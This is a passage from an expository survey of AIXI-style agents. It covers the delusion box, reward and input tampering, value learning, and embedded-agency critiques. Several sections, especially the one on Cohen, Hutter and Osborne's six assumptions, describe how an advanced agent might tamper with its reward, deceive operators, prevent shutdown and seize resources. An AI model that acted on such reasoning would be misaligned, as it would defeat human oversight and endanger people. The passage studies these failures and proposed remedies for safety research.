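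Hutter had guessed that AIXI would probably not "take drugs", because dying early would mean losing later reward. Using the delusion box causes no such loss. The reward-maximising agent alters only the reward and still receives the rest of its observations, so it can reason and act as well as before. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau consider this closer to human drug use. If the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, then in a simplified case the reward-maximising agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

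### Scoring the world instead of the picture

The goal-seeking agent shows that moving the score from the environment into the agent does not solve the problem. If the warehouse robot has a fixed utility function that counts packed parcels in its camera image, the box can show it an image full of packed parcels. Alternatively, the utility function could count the parcels the robot believes are really there. The table compares the two plans, assuming the robot stops packing once the box is running.

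| What the robot adds up | Ten steps of packing | One step on the box, then nine with it running |
|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 6 | 9 |
| Packed parcels in the image | 6 | 9 |
| Packed parcels in its model of the world | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, the robot's hypothesis about its environment includes the box. This hypothesis predicts a picture of packed parcels with an empty belt behind it. The utility function counts the parcels on the belt.

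Two proposals for revising AIXI differ on what the utility function should apply to. An online writer named Anja replaced the sum of rewards with a single utility value for the whole sequence of actions and observations. Alex Mennen, in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), objected that such an agent can optimise only its input, not aspects of the world that it cannot observe. Given the chance, it would arrange to see good things instead of making them happen. He wanted a utility function that could also apply to those unobserved aspects.

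The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions in the same year. With these, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from quantities in the model, including ones it never observes directly. Hibbard (2014) is a book on how to design ethical AI.

Hibbard's agent still works only from its history, but that history records its actions as well as its observations. The agent therefore knows when it has programmed the box and can discount the pictures that follow. If somebody else had secretly installed the box, the agent would believe the pictures. Scoring the modelled world removes the agent's motive to deceive itself, but its model can still be wrong.

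### A perfect measure of how good the world is

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already discovered the box. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for a way to control its reward. Cohen explained the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

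His thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number correctly measures how good the world is, so the designer does not have to worry about rewarding the wrong thing. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

Two models could explain the agent's past rewards. The reward could equal the number on the box (Cohen calls this the distal model) or the number the camera sees (the proximal model). The two numbers have always matched, so both models fit the agent's history equally well. The agent can find out which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then equals the number on the paper. In AIXI's terms, every program that computed the reward from the box has now printed a wrong percept and drops out of the sum.

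An agent convinced of the distal model would, by assumption, try to make the world better, but one that has adopted the proximal model will try to control what the camera sees. The argument that a real agent would try to control the camera's view, with disastrous results, relies on six assumptions.

The first assumption is that the agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would. Cohen imagines an agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To score well, it must work out in the first few attempts what earns points. Cohen accepts that a system can be very good at a single task without any idea of where its reward comes from, and restricts the argument to agents that have to learn what is wanted as they go along.

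**Assumption 2: it plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.** Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible hypotheses predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. This agent would be unlikely to try the sheet of paper, since some hypothesis will predict that this new action ends badly. Cohen doubts that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce such an agent unless someone aimed for it.

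**Assumption 3 is that the agent does not consider the proximal model far less plausible than the distal one from the start.** Cohen thinks this fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis, while the alternative involves a planet, a computer on it, and a way to interfere with that computer. But an agent that works in the physical world must understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. One of the interviewers suggested holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to teach the agent that such rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a way to tell the agent which rewards do not count, such as a button they press whenever a reward is not real. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. This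 hypothesis is slightly longer, and he thinks it worth investigating whether enough such tricks could make the agent ignore it.

**Assumption 4 is that testing sacrifices little reward.** Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent gives up one step of honest work, worth 0.6, to run the test, and that if the proximal model is true it can then collect 1 a step instead of 0.6. If the proximal model is 5 bits longer than the distal one, its probability is 1/33, and the test is worth running if at least about 50 steps remain. If it is 30 bits longer, at least about 1.6 billion steps must remain. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would not run the test in either case, and Cohen suggests building such short-sighted agents as a safeguard. AIXI would make the same calculation, and Orseau showed that it sometimes decides not to explore.

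**Assumption 5 is that the agent's actions give it some way to gain lasting control over its reward.** Cohen argues that an agent maximising long-term reward would always have reason to make its position more secure. If it could reduce the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it would use whatever resources that took, for example to build defences against comets. Those resources would include energy that humans need to grow food. Another interviewer objected that an agent could change a value in its own memory much more easily than take over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so an agent maximising long-term reward would have to prevent that too.

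One can try to make this assumption false with a setup Cohen describes, a sealed room in which a human operator talks to the agent by text. The agent cares only about reward received before the door opens, and opening the door early ends the episode. The agent might still deceive the operator, but it would have no reason to plan anything for the world outside.

**Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent beats a less able one in any contest that it can win.** The obvious reply is that other advanced agents could stand guard. Cohen thinks that guards which also maximise their reward would agree not to interfere in exchange for guaranteed reward. He thinks two equally capable agents would also cooperate, since a defence against comets protects both agents' rewards. These answers apply only to guards that maximise reward. Guards built to pursue something else might refuse the offer,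 but one would have to explain how to build them.

In The Decoder, a technology news outlet, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their conclusion depends on all six of their assumptions. If these were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 53 per cent. The argument against the reward signal needs only the first four, so someone who finds the takeover far-fetched can still agree that the agent would learn to value the camera's number over the state of the world, even with a perfect measure on display.

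### Two places to tamper

A designer who wants to keep most of reinforcement learning could instead try to remove the incentive to tamper with the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) separate two problems. The warehouse robot might rewrite the program that converts the state of the belt into a reward, which they call reward function tampering. Or it might feed the program false information, for instance by holding a picture in front of the camera, which they call RF-input tampering.

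They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's decisions, through facts about the world, to its utility. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), a fact on such a path may become an instrumental goal, something the agent controls to increase its utility. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, the program that will compute its future rewards is one of these facts. The remedy is to change the agent's objective to remove this path.

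To address reward function tampering, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend "current-RF optimization" in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent predicts which states a plan will lead to and scores them with the reward function it has now, not the one it would have by then. Suppose the robot considers rewriting its program to give a reward of 1 for an empty belt. Its present function scores ten steps with an empty belt at 0 and ten steps of packing at 6, so it packs.

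An agent that judges plans by its present reward function has a reason to resist when designers try to correct a mistake in that function, because the correction looks bad by the present function's standards. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its reward function would never change. It has no reason to protect or alter the function, but its plans can become inconsistent, since the agent may later undo what it began.

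Keeping the current function does not solve the problem of false inputs. As in Hibbard's solution, the agent has to score what it believes about the belt instead of what its sensors report, and the designer must still supply the function that does the scoring.

### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes an agent that is unsure which utility function is the right one. As LessWrong's *Value learning* explains, Dewey rejected plain reinforcement learning because maximising a particular reward can diverge from maximising what people value. His alternative resembles AIXI but weighs possible utility functions by their probabilities, just as AIXI weighs possible environments. In simplified notation, it chooses

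$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P(h\mid a_k)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where h is a possible complete history that continues the present one and U is a possible utility function. For each future, the agent asks how likely its action makes it, which utility functions the evidence in that future would support, and how good the future is by their standards.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that brings you a sandwich, either at home or at the office. Suppose the drone believes you are equally likely to want the sandwich in either place. A correct delivery is worth 1 at the office but only 0.5 at home, because the sandwich gets cold on the way. A delivery to the wrong place is worth nothing. If the drone flies straight to the office, its expected value is 0.5. If it asks first, its expected value is half of 1 plus half of 0.5, or 0.75, so it asks without having been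 programmed to.

The drone could also ask a leading question. Suppose "You'd like it at the office, wouldn't you?" always gets a yes. If the drone's rule treats every yes as proof, this question is worth 1, and the drone prefers it to the honest one. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Stuart Armstrong investigates when agents that learn their values during development have this kind of motive to influence what they learn, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that does not have it.

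A more careful learning rule would take into account that the leading question gets a yes whatever you want. The answer then tells the drone nothing, the probabilities stay at one half each, and the question is worth only 0.5. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls this kind of learning process "uninfluenceable", because the agent's actions reveal facts about the right reward function but never change them. Such learning resembles ordinary Bayesian updating and makes manipulation impossible. The paper also describes an algorithm that is supposed to ask users for a secret password but has an incentive to give it to them, because it indirectly earns reward when they type it correctly.

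Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, propose an alternative in which the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, not as the thing to maximise. A reward that the agent has given itself carries no such information. They also constrain the agent's actions, and they define the constraint through the agent's own beliefs, so the designer does not need to list every action that would count as cheating.

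Replacing the reward signal moves the difficulty into the assumptions that connect evidence with values. Cohen points out that a similar argument applies to agents that infer people's goals from their behaviour. Such an agent could hypothesise that people act to achieve good outcomes, or that they act to get human-like actions recorded on its machine, since their behaviour reliably produces those recordings too. An agent that settled on the second hypothesis would have an incentive to control the recordings. Cohen thinks this hypothesis may be less plausible than its equivalent in the case of reward, but a designer still has to make sure that the agent's prior reflects that.

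### Hypotheses that stop predicting

None of these proposals defines expected utility for every environment that AIXI considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) take up this problem in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions on whole histories and allows environments that send no reward at all. One motive is that AIXI would arguably seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it. Another is that letting users specify the utility function might help with alignment.

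Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions partway through a history. A program may print three percepts and then run forever without printing a fourth, and no algorithm can identify and remove all such programs in advance. Suppose a history has total weight 1/8, and its two possible continuations have weights 1/16 and 1/32. The missing 1/32 belongs to hypotheses that predict nothing further. Wyeth and Hutter call this shortfall the semimeasure loss.

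If a hypothesis stops producing percepts, it describes only the beginning of a history. When utility is a sum of rewards, the standard formula adds no reward after that point. A utility function defined on whole histories needs an explicit rule for scoring an incomplete history.

On the usual reading, the missing weight is the probability that the agent dies. The history then ends, and the utility function must assign a value to a life of that length. Death is worth 0, which has the odd effect that an agent expecting only negative rewards would do best to die. This is also why adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged only when the probabilities add up to 1.

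Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that hypotheses tend to stop predicting where an agent is likely to die. They suggest that the missing weight may instead represent ignorance, meaning that something will happen next but these hypotheses do not predict what. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing weight, and needs a rule for choosing an action when they disagree.

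The rule they examine uses the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value. One can compute an ordinary expected value by taking each level b in turn, finding the probability that utility reaches at least b, and adding up these probabilities over all levels:

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

Here u is the non-negative utility and ν gives the weights. The Choquet integral uses the same formula when the weights are not additive. A hypothesis that has stopped counts towards utility level b only if every possible continuation would reach b. The missing weight therefore goes to the worst continuation, and the agent picks the action whose worst case is best.

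An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows that the reading can matter. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the predictions have a 1/2 chance of stopping before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. For action 2, the chance of receiving each successive reward also halves, so under the death reading always choosing it is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 2/3, which makes action 1 better.

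Under the ignorance reading, with 1 and 2 as the only possible rewards, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step. If predictions stop after t rewards of 2, the guaranteed total is 2 − 2⁻ᵗ. Averaged over all stopping times, this gives 4/3, so action 2 becomes the better choice. If 0 were also a possible reward, the two readings would agree, because the worst continuation would give no reward, just like death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for non-negative rewards that include 0, the Choquet integral always gives AIXI's standard value.

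For suitable utility functions, a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below, with improving estimates that never exceed it. This is not possible in general under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter, who describe their analysis as exploratory, note that this advantage does not by itself improve the best known approximations to AIXI, and that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

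Their extension also requires the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change total utility only slightly. In their example of what can go wrong without continuity, an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal. With continuity, an optimal policy exists. However, the theorem does not ensure that the utility function tracks the world, and a function that treats the camera image as accurate would still favour the delusion box.

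### Goals that a sum of rewards cannot express

The opposing view is that reward can already express any goal. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the reward hypothesis, which states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the field's dogmas. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which conditions a person's preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it.

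Rewards that each depend only on the latest step cannot represent some goals. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and should turn the same way at both, whether left or right. The rewards for left-left and right-right add up to the same total as those for left-right and right-left, because each pair of routes contains each turn at each junction once. So the two consistent routes cannot both score higher than the two mixed ones. AIXI does not have this limitation, because its environment can base the second reward on both turns.

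Other goals cannot be expressed even by rewards with memory. "No number of packed parcels justifies any extra risk of injury" gives safety absolute priority, but in a sum of ordinary rewards, enough parcels always outweigh a small enough risk. "Pack as much as possible while keeping the chance of an accident below 1 per cent" sets a limit on a probability, which an expected sum of rewards cannot represent. Rewards also cannot exactly express "return to the charger infinitely often", because no finite stretch of history affects whether that goal is met.

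Replacing reward with a utility function does not help with the first two of these goals, because an agent that maximises expected utility weighs risks in the same way as one that maximises expected reward. The case for replacing the signal therefore depends much more on tampering than on expressiveness.

### What the replacement costs

Somebody has to specify the utility function, or at least the rule by which the agent learns it. With an external reward, a trainer can judge what the agent did without being able to define good work, but a utility function must give the right answer in advance for situations that nobody has seen. Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* describes a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer by finding a process that eliminates cancerous cells from the human body. The system will do what its program specifies, which could differ greatly from what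 its designers intended, since killing the patient also eliminates the cancerous cells.

Peter de Blanc proved in 2009 that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent that considers every computable hypothesis and has a utility function with no upper limit cannot assign any policy an expected utility. This is because short programs can describe enormous numbers. Suppose utility is the number of parcels packed, and a 60-bit hypothesis predicts that some action will pack 2¹⁰²⁴ of them. Its weight of 2⁻⁶⁰ hardly reduces that figure, and another hypothesis only a few bits longer predicts 2²⁰⁴⁸. The sum of the weighted utilities does not converge, so the agent cannot determine which action is better.

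AIXI avoids this because its rewards lie within fixed limits. A designer can also put an upper bound on the utility function, and Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition already implies one. But then the agent must become nearly indifferent to further improvements at some point, which the designer has to choose.

The concepts in the utility function may also stop fitting the agent's model of the world. A robot's first model might contain parcels as distinct objects, while a better one might replace them with particles and forces. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011 and proposed translating the old model's states into the new model's by finding the closest match in how they behave. AIXI would need such a translation for every program in its sum, since programs that predict the same percepts can represent the world differently. With a poor translation, the robot would predict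 the warehouse perfectly but pursue something other than packed parcels. An external reward needs no translation, because every program in AIXI's sum outputs it in the same place.

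## The case that a model of intelligence must place the agent inside its world

Every program in AIXI's sum passes the reward across a boundary from the environment to the agent. Replacing the reward with a utility function does not remove this boundary. A real robot has no such boundary. Its processor, memory and reward wire are made of the same kind of matter as the parcels it packs, and a falling shelf can crush any of them. Some critics conclude that AIXI is a theory of the wrong kind of agent, because every real agent is part of the world it reasons about.

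### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its world and one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, acts on it only with the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never needs to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of parts that she could improve or break. Her own choice is also one of the facts about the world that she is trying to work out.

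AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good theory of Emmy. They think AIXI explains only part of what Emmy does. She may learn by something close to Bayes' rule, as AIXI does, but she also has to use theories whose consequences she can't fully work out, and to rely on a future self that may be cleverer than she is. They don't fault AIXI for being impossible to run. When they imagine a programmer rejecting an abstract model as too slow to use, they side with the theorist who replies that the model is there to explain something.

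### Why no hypothesis contains AIXI

Each hypothesis in AIXI's equation is a program that a computer could run. To simulate a world containing AIXI, a program would have to compute AIXI's actions, which no program can do. So none of the worlds AIXI considers contains AIXI.

Limiting the computation does not help. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, whose hypotheses are programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl itself takes about t × 2ˡ steps per cycle, far more than any of its hypotheses can take. If l is 1,000, that is over 10³⁰⁰ steps.

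The omission does little harm to prediction. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, one can think of the universal prior as a panel of experts that earn trust by predicting well. If an expert starts with a thousandth of the trust, the panel's total error can exceed that expert's by at most about 10 bits. This bound holds whatever produces the data, so even in a world that contained AIXI, it would predict almost as well as the best computable predictor. There is no such guarantee for actions. The existing proofs that AIXI or its variants act well assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If it isn't, the agent's probabilities can swing between hypotheses forever, and its beliefs about hidden causes can be badly wrong.

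### Bensinger's three charges

Rob Bensinger wrote *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue between himself and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. He argues that AIXI cannot represent its own death, that its goals concern only its inputs, and that it has no model of itself as something that can change.

Bensinger illustrates the first objection with an example in which AIXI drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. He thinks AIXI would predict that its percepts will continue, perhaps with a clearer view because the camera is no longer in the way. The second objection is that AIXI treats the outside world only as an explanation for its sensor data, which is also why it would use the delusion box that Ring and Orseau describe.

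The third objection is the most fundamental. AIXI can study human brains and predict what a blow would do to them, but Bensinger argues that it cannot regard itself as a brain of the same kind, so it learns nothing from their injuries about what a blow would do to its own thinking. A person who has never had a concussion can make that inference. Bensinger thinks an agent needs "bridge hypotheses", which are revisable beliefs about how its experiences correspond to physical events. AIXI has only a fixed rule that its experiences are whatever the right program prints.

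Xia suggests training AIXI to be careful by lowering its reward slightly whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which may differ from what is dangerous. Even after a small penalty for approaching the cliff, there could still be a large reward at the bottom as far as AIXI can tell. AIXI would also notice that the penalties come from people pressing a button, so it would have reason to test whether they stop when nobody is there.

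### Death as a blank screen

One of three anonymous AIXI specialists who commented on Bensinger's arguments argued that AIXI can represent its own death. The specialist saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and observing "black" or "nothing" forever with a fixed reward, possibly the lowest one. AIXI considers every computable environment, including those in which a falling anvil has this result. It may not know beforehand that the anvil is deadly, but the same is true of any learner, including a human.

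This answers the literal charge. Some of AIXI's hypotheses even stop printing percepts, which is usually taken to mean that the agent has died. But AIXI must also assign death a high probability at the right moment. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes adding a DEATH symbol to the programs' output. Bensinger replies that for any program that prints the past correctly and then DEATH forever, there is always a shorter one that prints the same past and continues with more percepts. He grants that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, Solomonoff's predictor would predict 2 and then zeros, but a robot's experiences do not usually dwindle like this just before it jumps off a cliff.

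In his reply, he underestimates what a program with a good model of physics can do. Suppose AIXI's leading hypothesis simulates the warehouse and prints the voltage on the camera cable. When the simulated anvil cuts the cable, the voltage falls to zero and the program prints a blank picture, without a special rule about death. A program that kept printing normal pictures would need an extra rule. AIXI could find the simpler program by watching other cameras break, or by unplugging its own for a minute.

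A mistake that the agent can make only once is a harder test. Suppose the robot has 100 steps left, and honest packing earns 0.6 a step, or 60 in total. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. Under the first, crushing its head brings a reward of 0 at every step from then on, and under the second it brings a reward of 1. AIXI will drop the anvil if it gives the second hypothesis a probability above 0.6. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts until the anvil falls, so the robot's experience has not changed the ratio of their probabilities, and any evidence that could change it would come too late to prevent the mistake.

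The outcome therefore depends on the lengths of the two programs. If the promising hypothesis needs 20 extra bits to make an exception for this robot's head, its probability is about one in a million, and AIXI leaves the anvil alone. If the program with the exception is shorter, AIXI dies. The specialist is right that other learners face the same difficulty. People cope with it partly because they are born with fears and can watch others die. A prior that favors short programs may or may not protect AIXI equally well.

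### Damage to the agent that reads the reward

In a physical robot, the reward signal travels along a wire into a memory, and a processor adds up the rewards and picks the next action. The robot can damage any of these parts. AIXI can represent a broken wire, because that changes which rewards arrive, but its equation has no term for damage to the memory or the processor. The equation assumes that every reward will be read correctly. By maximizing over actions in later cycles, it also assumes that the same agent will still be choosing the best action.

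The specialist replied that AIXI can treat such damage as a change in the environment. If the command for the left arm starts moving the right arm after cycle 718, AIXI is in a world where that command's effect changes at that point. AIXI can handle any damage that a program can describe this way. The reply works for prediction, but it depends on an intact AIXI outside the broken robot, still sending it commands. The robot's processor can still learn from the blank pictures after a cable is cut, but if the processor itself is damaged, nothing in the robot computes AIXI's equation any longer, so nothing in it can learn from the damage.

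Nate Soares constructed two games in which the agent's processor matters even though nothing breaks. In one, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and another, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will drop its cargo if Rob commits to dropping its own. To check, Omega reads the first eight registers of Rob's computer, which must hold a program that will drop Rob's cargo and do nothing else on that turn. A short hand-written program can win, but AIXItl never does, no matter how large it is or how long it trains, because it can write only to its output register and Omega reads the others too.

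In the other game, Omega can detect heat from Rob's processor. Both robots get 2 if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but working out how takes a long computation that warms his processor, and a wary Omega responds to the warmth with a move that gives both of them 1. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs before every move, so it always produces the heat that Omega treats as a sign of exploitation.

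A commenter found that AIXItl could get around the first game if its actions were whole new programs for the robot and it were restored from a backup after each one had run. This version could satisfy Omega, but it still would not understand that it might die, and it would have no control over the backup. One can design a game to defeat any given agent, but Soares's games are not unfair in that way, since very simple programs do well in them. The games show that AIXItl is not the best program to install in a robot. AIXI could still serve as a standard for agents that affect the world only through their chosen actions.

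### An agent that doubts it has any effect

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano describes a stranger failure in a hypothetical computer that runs an approximation of AIXI inside an indestructible box, with one wire in and one wire out. He supposes that the machine has discovered the laws of physics, and that it takes another 10,000 bits to specify where in the universe the wires are and what they carry.

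The machine can explain its percepts with either of two hypotheses. The first is that its outputs determine what happens on the outgoing wire. The second is that physics determines everything, including the signal on that wire, and the machine's outputs make no difference. Both predict every percept correctly, because physics does govern the computer. But the second doesn't need to connect the machine's outputs to a wire, and Christiano estimates that it is about 10,000 bits shorter. The machine therefore assigns almost all its probability to the hypothesis that its outputs have no effect.

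That belief alone would not change the machine's behaviour, because a hypothesis that gives every action the same value doesn't affect which action ranks best. The choice then depends on the remaining hypotheses, and many odd ones are shorter than the sensible one. One odd hypothesis is that the machine's outputs do nothing unless it sends a particular string of 19 bits, which brings a large reward. The machine would try that string, get nothing, and move on to the next odd hypothesis. Christiano grants that the odd hypotheses might cancel one another out but thinks this extremely unlikely.

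A commenter objected that AIXI's programs receive its actions as input, so a program gains nothing by predicting them. The objection seems right for AIXI itself, and no program could work out AIXI's actions from physics anyway. But Christiano's argument is about a machine that a computer can run. Such a machine might escape the problem because it cannot simulate itself, and so cannot confirm that physics alone predicts its outputs. Christiano thinks this protection is fragile, because the machine would lose it by observing its own hardware. The trouble is the same as with the anvil and the dogmatic prior. Neither hypothesis will ever make a wrong prediction, because they differ only on what would happen if the machine acted differently.

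### What the boundary is good for

AIXI can evaluate actions it won't take because it is separate from its environment. Each program it uses to model the environment takes actions as inputs, so each program determines what would follow Left and what would follow Right, even when AIXI is certain to go Left. An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world loses this separation, and Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note to show how badly its reasoning can go wrong.

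Their agent knows its own program and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 gives it 5 and taking the $10 gives it 0, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Now suppose such a proof exists. The agent finds it, takes the $5, and gets 5. The statement "if it takes the $10, it gets 0" is then true as well, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So a proof of the whole statement would make the statement true. According to Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the $5.

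Uncertainty does not reliably solve this problem. Forcing the agent to act at random now and then gives it real evidence about both notes, but the results of a random act can mislead. For example, an interviewer who can read a security guard's intentions might overlook one random theft but would never hire a guard who steals as a matter of policy. Humans take the $10 without difficulty, and nobody has a formal account of how. Defenders of AIXI can fairly point out that removing the boundary between agent and world creates problems that AIXI doesn't have.

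### Letting the world run the agent

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and world in two stages, first letting the world change the agent. The abstract of *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) reports that once the environment can alter an agent's memory, only truly random behaviour is optimal in certain environments. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, also by Orseau and Ring, lets the environment alter the agent's program too. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the one it will actually have. At this stage an unlimited computer outside the world still does the agent's computation.

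In their final model, the environment does the computing as well. The best agent is

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π₁ is the program of at most l̃ bits that the designers place in the world, and πₜ is what that program has become by step t. The term ρ is the designers' best estimate of how the world develops, u is a score between 0 and 1, and γ weights the steps so that the total stays finite. AIXI's equation takes a maximum in every cycle, but this one takes a maximum only at the start, when the designers choose π₁. The world then runs without any further choice by the designers.

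Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a small square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. The score is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise, and moving patterns from outside can destroy it. Suppose only three steps count, with equal weight. A square that sits still and survives each step with probability 1/2 has an expected average score of (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125)/3, or about 0.29. If it dodges well enough to survive each step with probability 0.9, that rises to about 0.81. This setup needs no special symbol for death, because the score is 0 once the heart is destroyed.

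Nobody sends this agent a reward. The score is part of the definition of the best program, and the program need not represent it. The score is still external in that someone outside has to choose it and compare the programs. Demski and Garrabrant object to defining intelligence by what a superintelligent designer would pick from outside the world, because Emmy has to think from within it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring admit that they know far too little about ρ, the universe we live in. Their model is the most faithful to the agent's physical situation, but it gives the least guidance about how an agent should reason.

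### Agents that can model one another

Two AIXIs playing a game against each other run into self-reference even if nothing can damage them. Neither can hold a correct hypothesis about the other, since the other is not computable. If each could run a copy of the other to see what it would do, the simulations would never end. For the players to learn about each other, each one's prior must give some probability to the strategy the other actually uses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Adding the missing strategy to each player's list of possible strategies can't satisfy this condition, because a player with a longer list may play differently, and the other's list then lacks the new strategy.

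Reflective oracles avoid this circularity. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a computer can't, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program will print 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so both answers would be wrong. A reflective oracle instead answers yes half the time. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, a borderline case where the rules allow a random answer.

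Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use this device in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. They prove that when Bayesian players with such beliefs repeat a known game forever, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy alone. The result also holds for players who don't know the game if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting on it for a while. A program can approximate these strategies with ever better guesses, although it can't determine how close it has come. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future actions.

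The construction answers the formal objection that AIXI's hypotheses can't contain agents like AIXI. It does less to address the anvil problem, because a game in this framework receives the players' moves and returns percepts but can't directly rewrite a player's program. The reward still comes from outside the agent, since the game sends each player a number between 0 and 1 with every observation. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but they see the agents' unlimited computing power as a serious limitation because it makes it unclear how the agents would treat self-improvement.

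### Predicting one's own actions

A simpler repair is to let AIXI predict its actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that print the entire history, including the agent's actions, and it gives more weight to programs that predict both well.

This changes what the agent infers from its own actions. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. One predicts that the agent will press a button with probability 0.9 and that pressing brings a reward of 1. The other predicts that the agent will press it with probability 0.1 and that pressing brings a reward of 0. For ordinary AIXI, pressing has an expected reward of 0.5. Joint AIXI treats the press as evidence for the first hypothesis, which raises that hypothesis's probability to 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.9. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory.

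Most researchers had assumed without proof that such an agent would fail. Joint AIXI is no more computable than AIXI, so its actions don't come from any of its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Their negative result concerns a very simple environment that returns each action as the next percept. For some sequence of actions, the joint predictor infinitely often gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed number less than 1. These probabilities multiply, so the probability it gives the whole run of correct percepts shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor always gives this run at least some fixed positive probability, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses.

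The predictor needs a small change to learn every deterministic environment that a program can compute. Its probabilities for the next symbol must be rescaled at every step so that they add up to exactly 1, even though some programs stop printing. Then, as long as the history continues forever, the probability it gives to the next percept tends to 1 whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but they leave the question open.

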